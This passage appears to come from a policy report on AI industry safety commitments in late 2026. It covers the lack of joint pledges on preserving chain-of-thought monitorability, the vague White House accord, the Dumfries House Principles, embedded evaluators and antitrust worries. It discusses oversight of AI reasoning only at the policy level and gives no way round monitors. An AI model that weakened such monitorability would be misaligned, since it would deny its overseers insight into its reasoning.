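News coverage from September to early December 2026 mentions no joint or conditional commitment on monitorability or method disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Frontier Model Forum. The companies may have discussed one privately. Before OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, he had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. In September an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The closest thing to a shared position on monitorability is still a set of non-binding recommendations in the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote, as TNW notes.

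In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies made two broader promises together. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The controls cover models' alignment during training, so an auditor might have reason to ask about rewards. But the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A critic in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* says it also leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. In the two-company example, a promise this vague would barely raise the chance of exposure.

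The other joint promise is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December. Participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies helped write the ten voluntary principles. One is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). The reported text does not specify what companies should be transparent about, or to whom.

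Companies have had more success matching each other's individual promises. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has since named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and says evaluators will be able to observe training and examine how it builds models. However, Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published perplexity figures for their pretrained models. draganover wants every leading company to also publish how perplexity relates to what its models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done.

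Competition law may be one reason the companies act in parallel. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the companies need a waiver before agreeing to slow down together, because a court might treat the agreement as collusion. On 20 September, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action over the industry leaders' calls for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. A promise by each company to publish its own depth figures would probably carry less legal risk than a joint ban on an architecture, because each company could still build the model it wanted.
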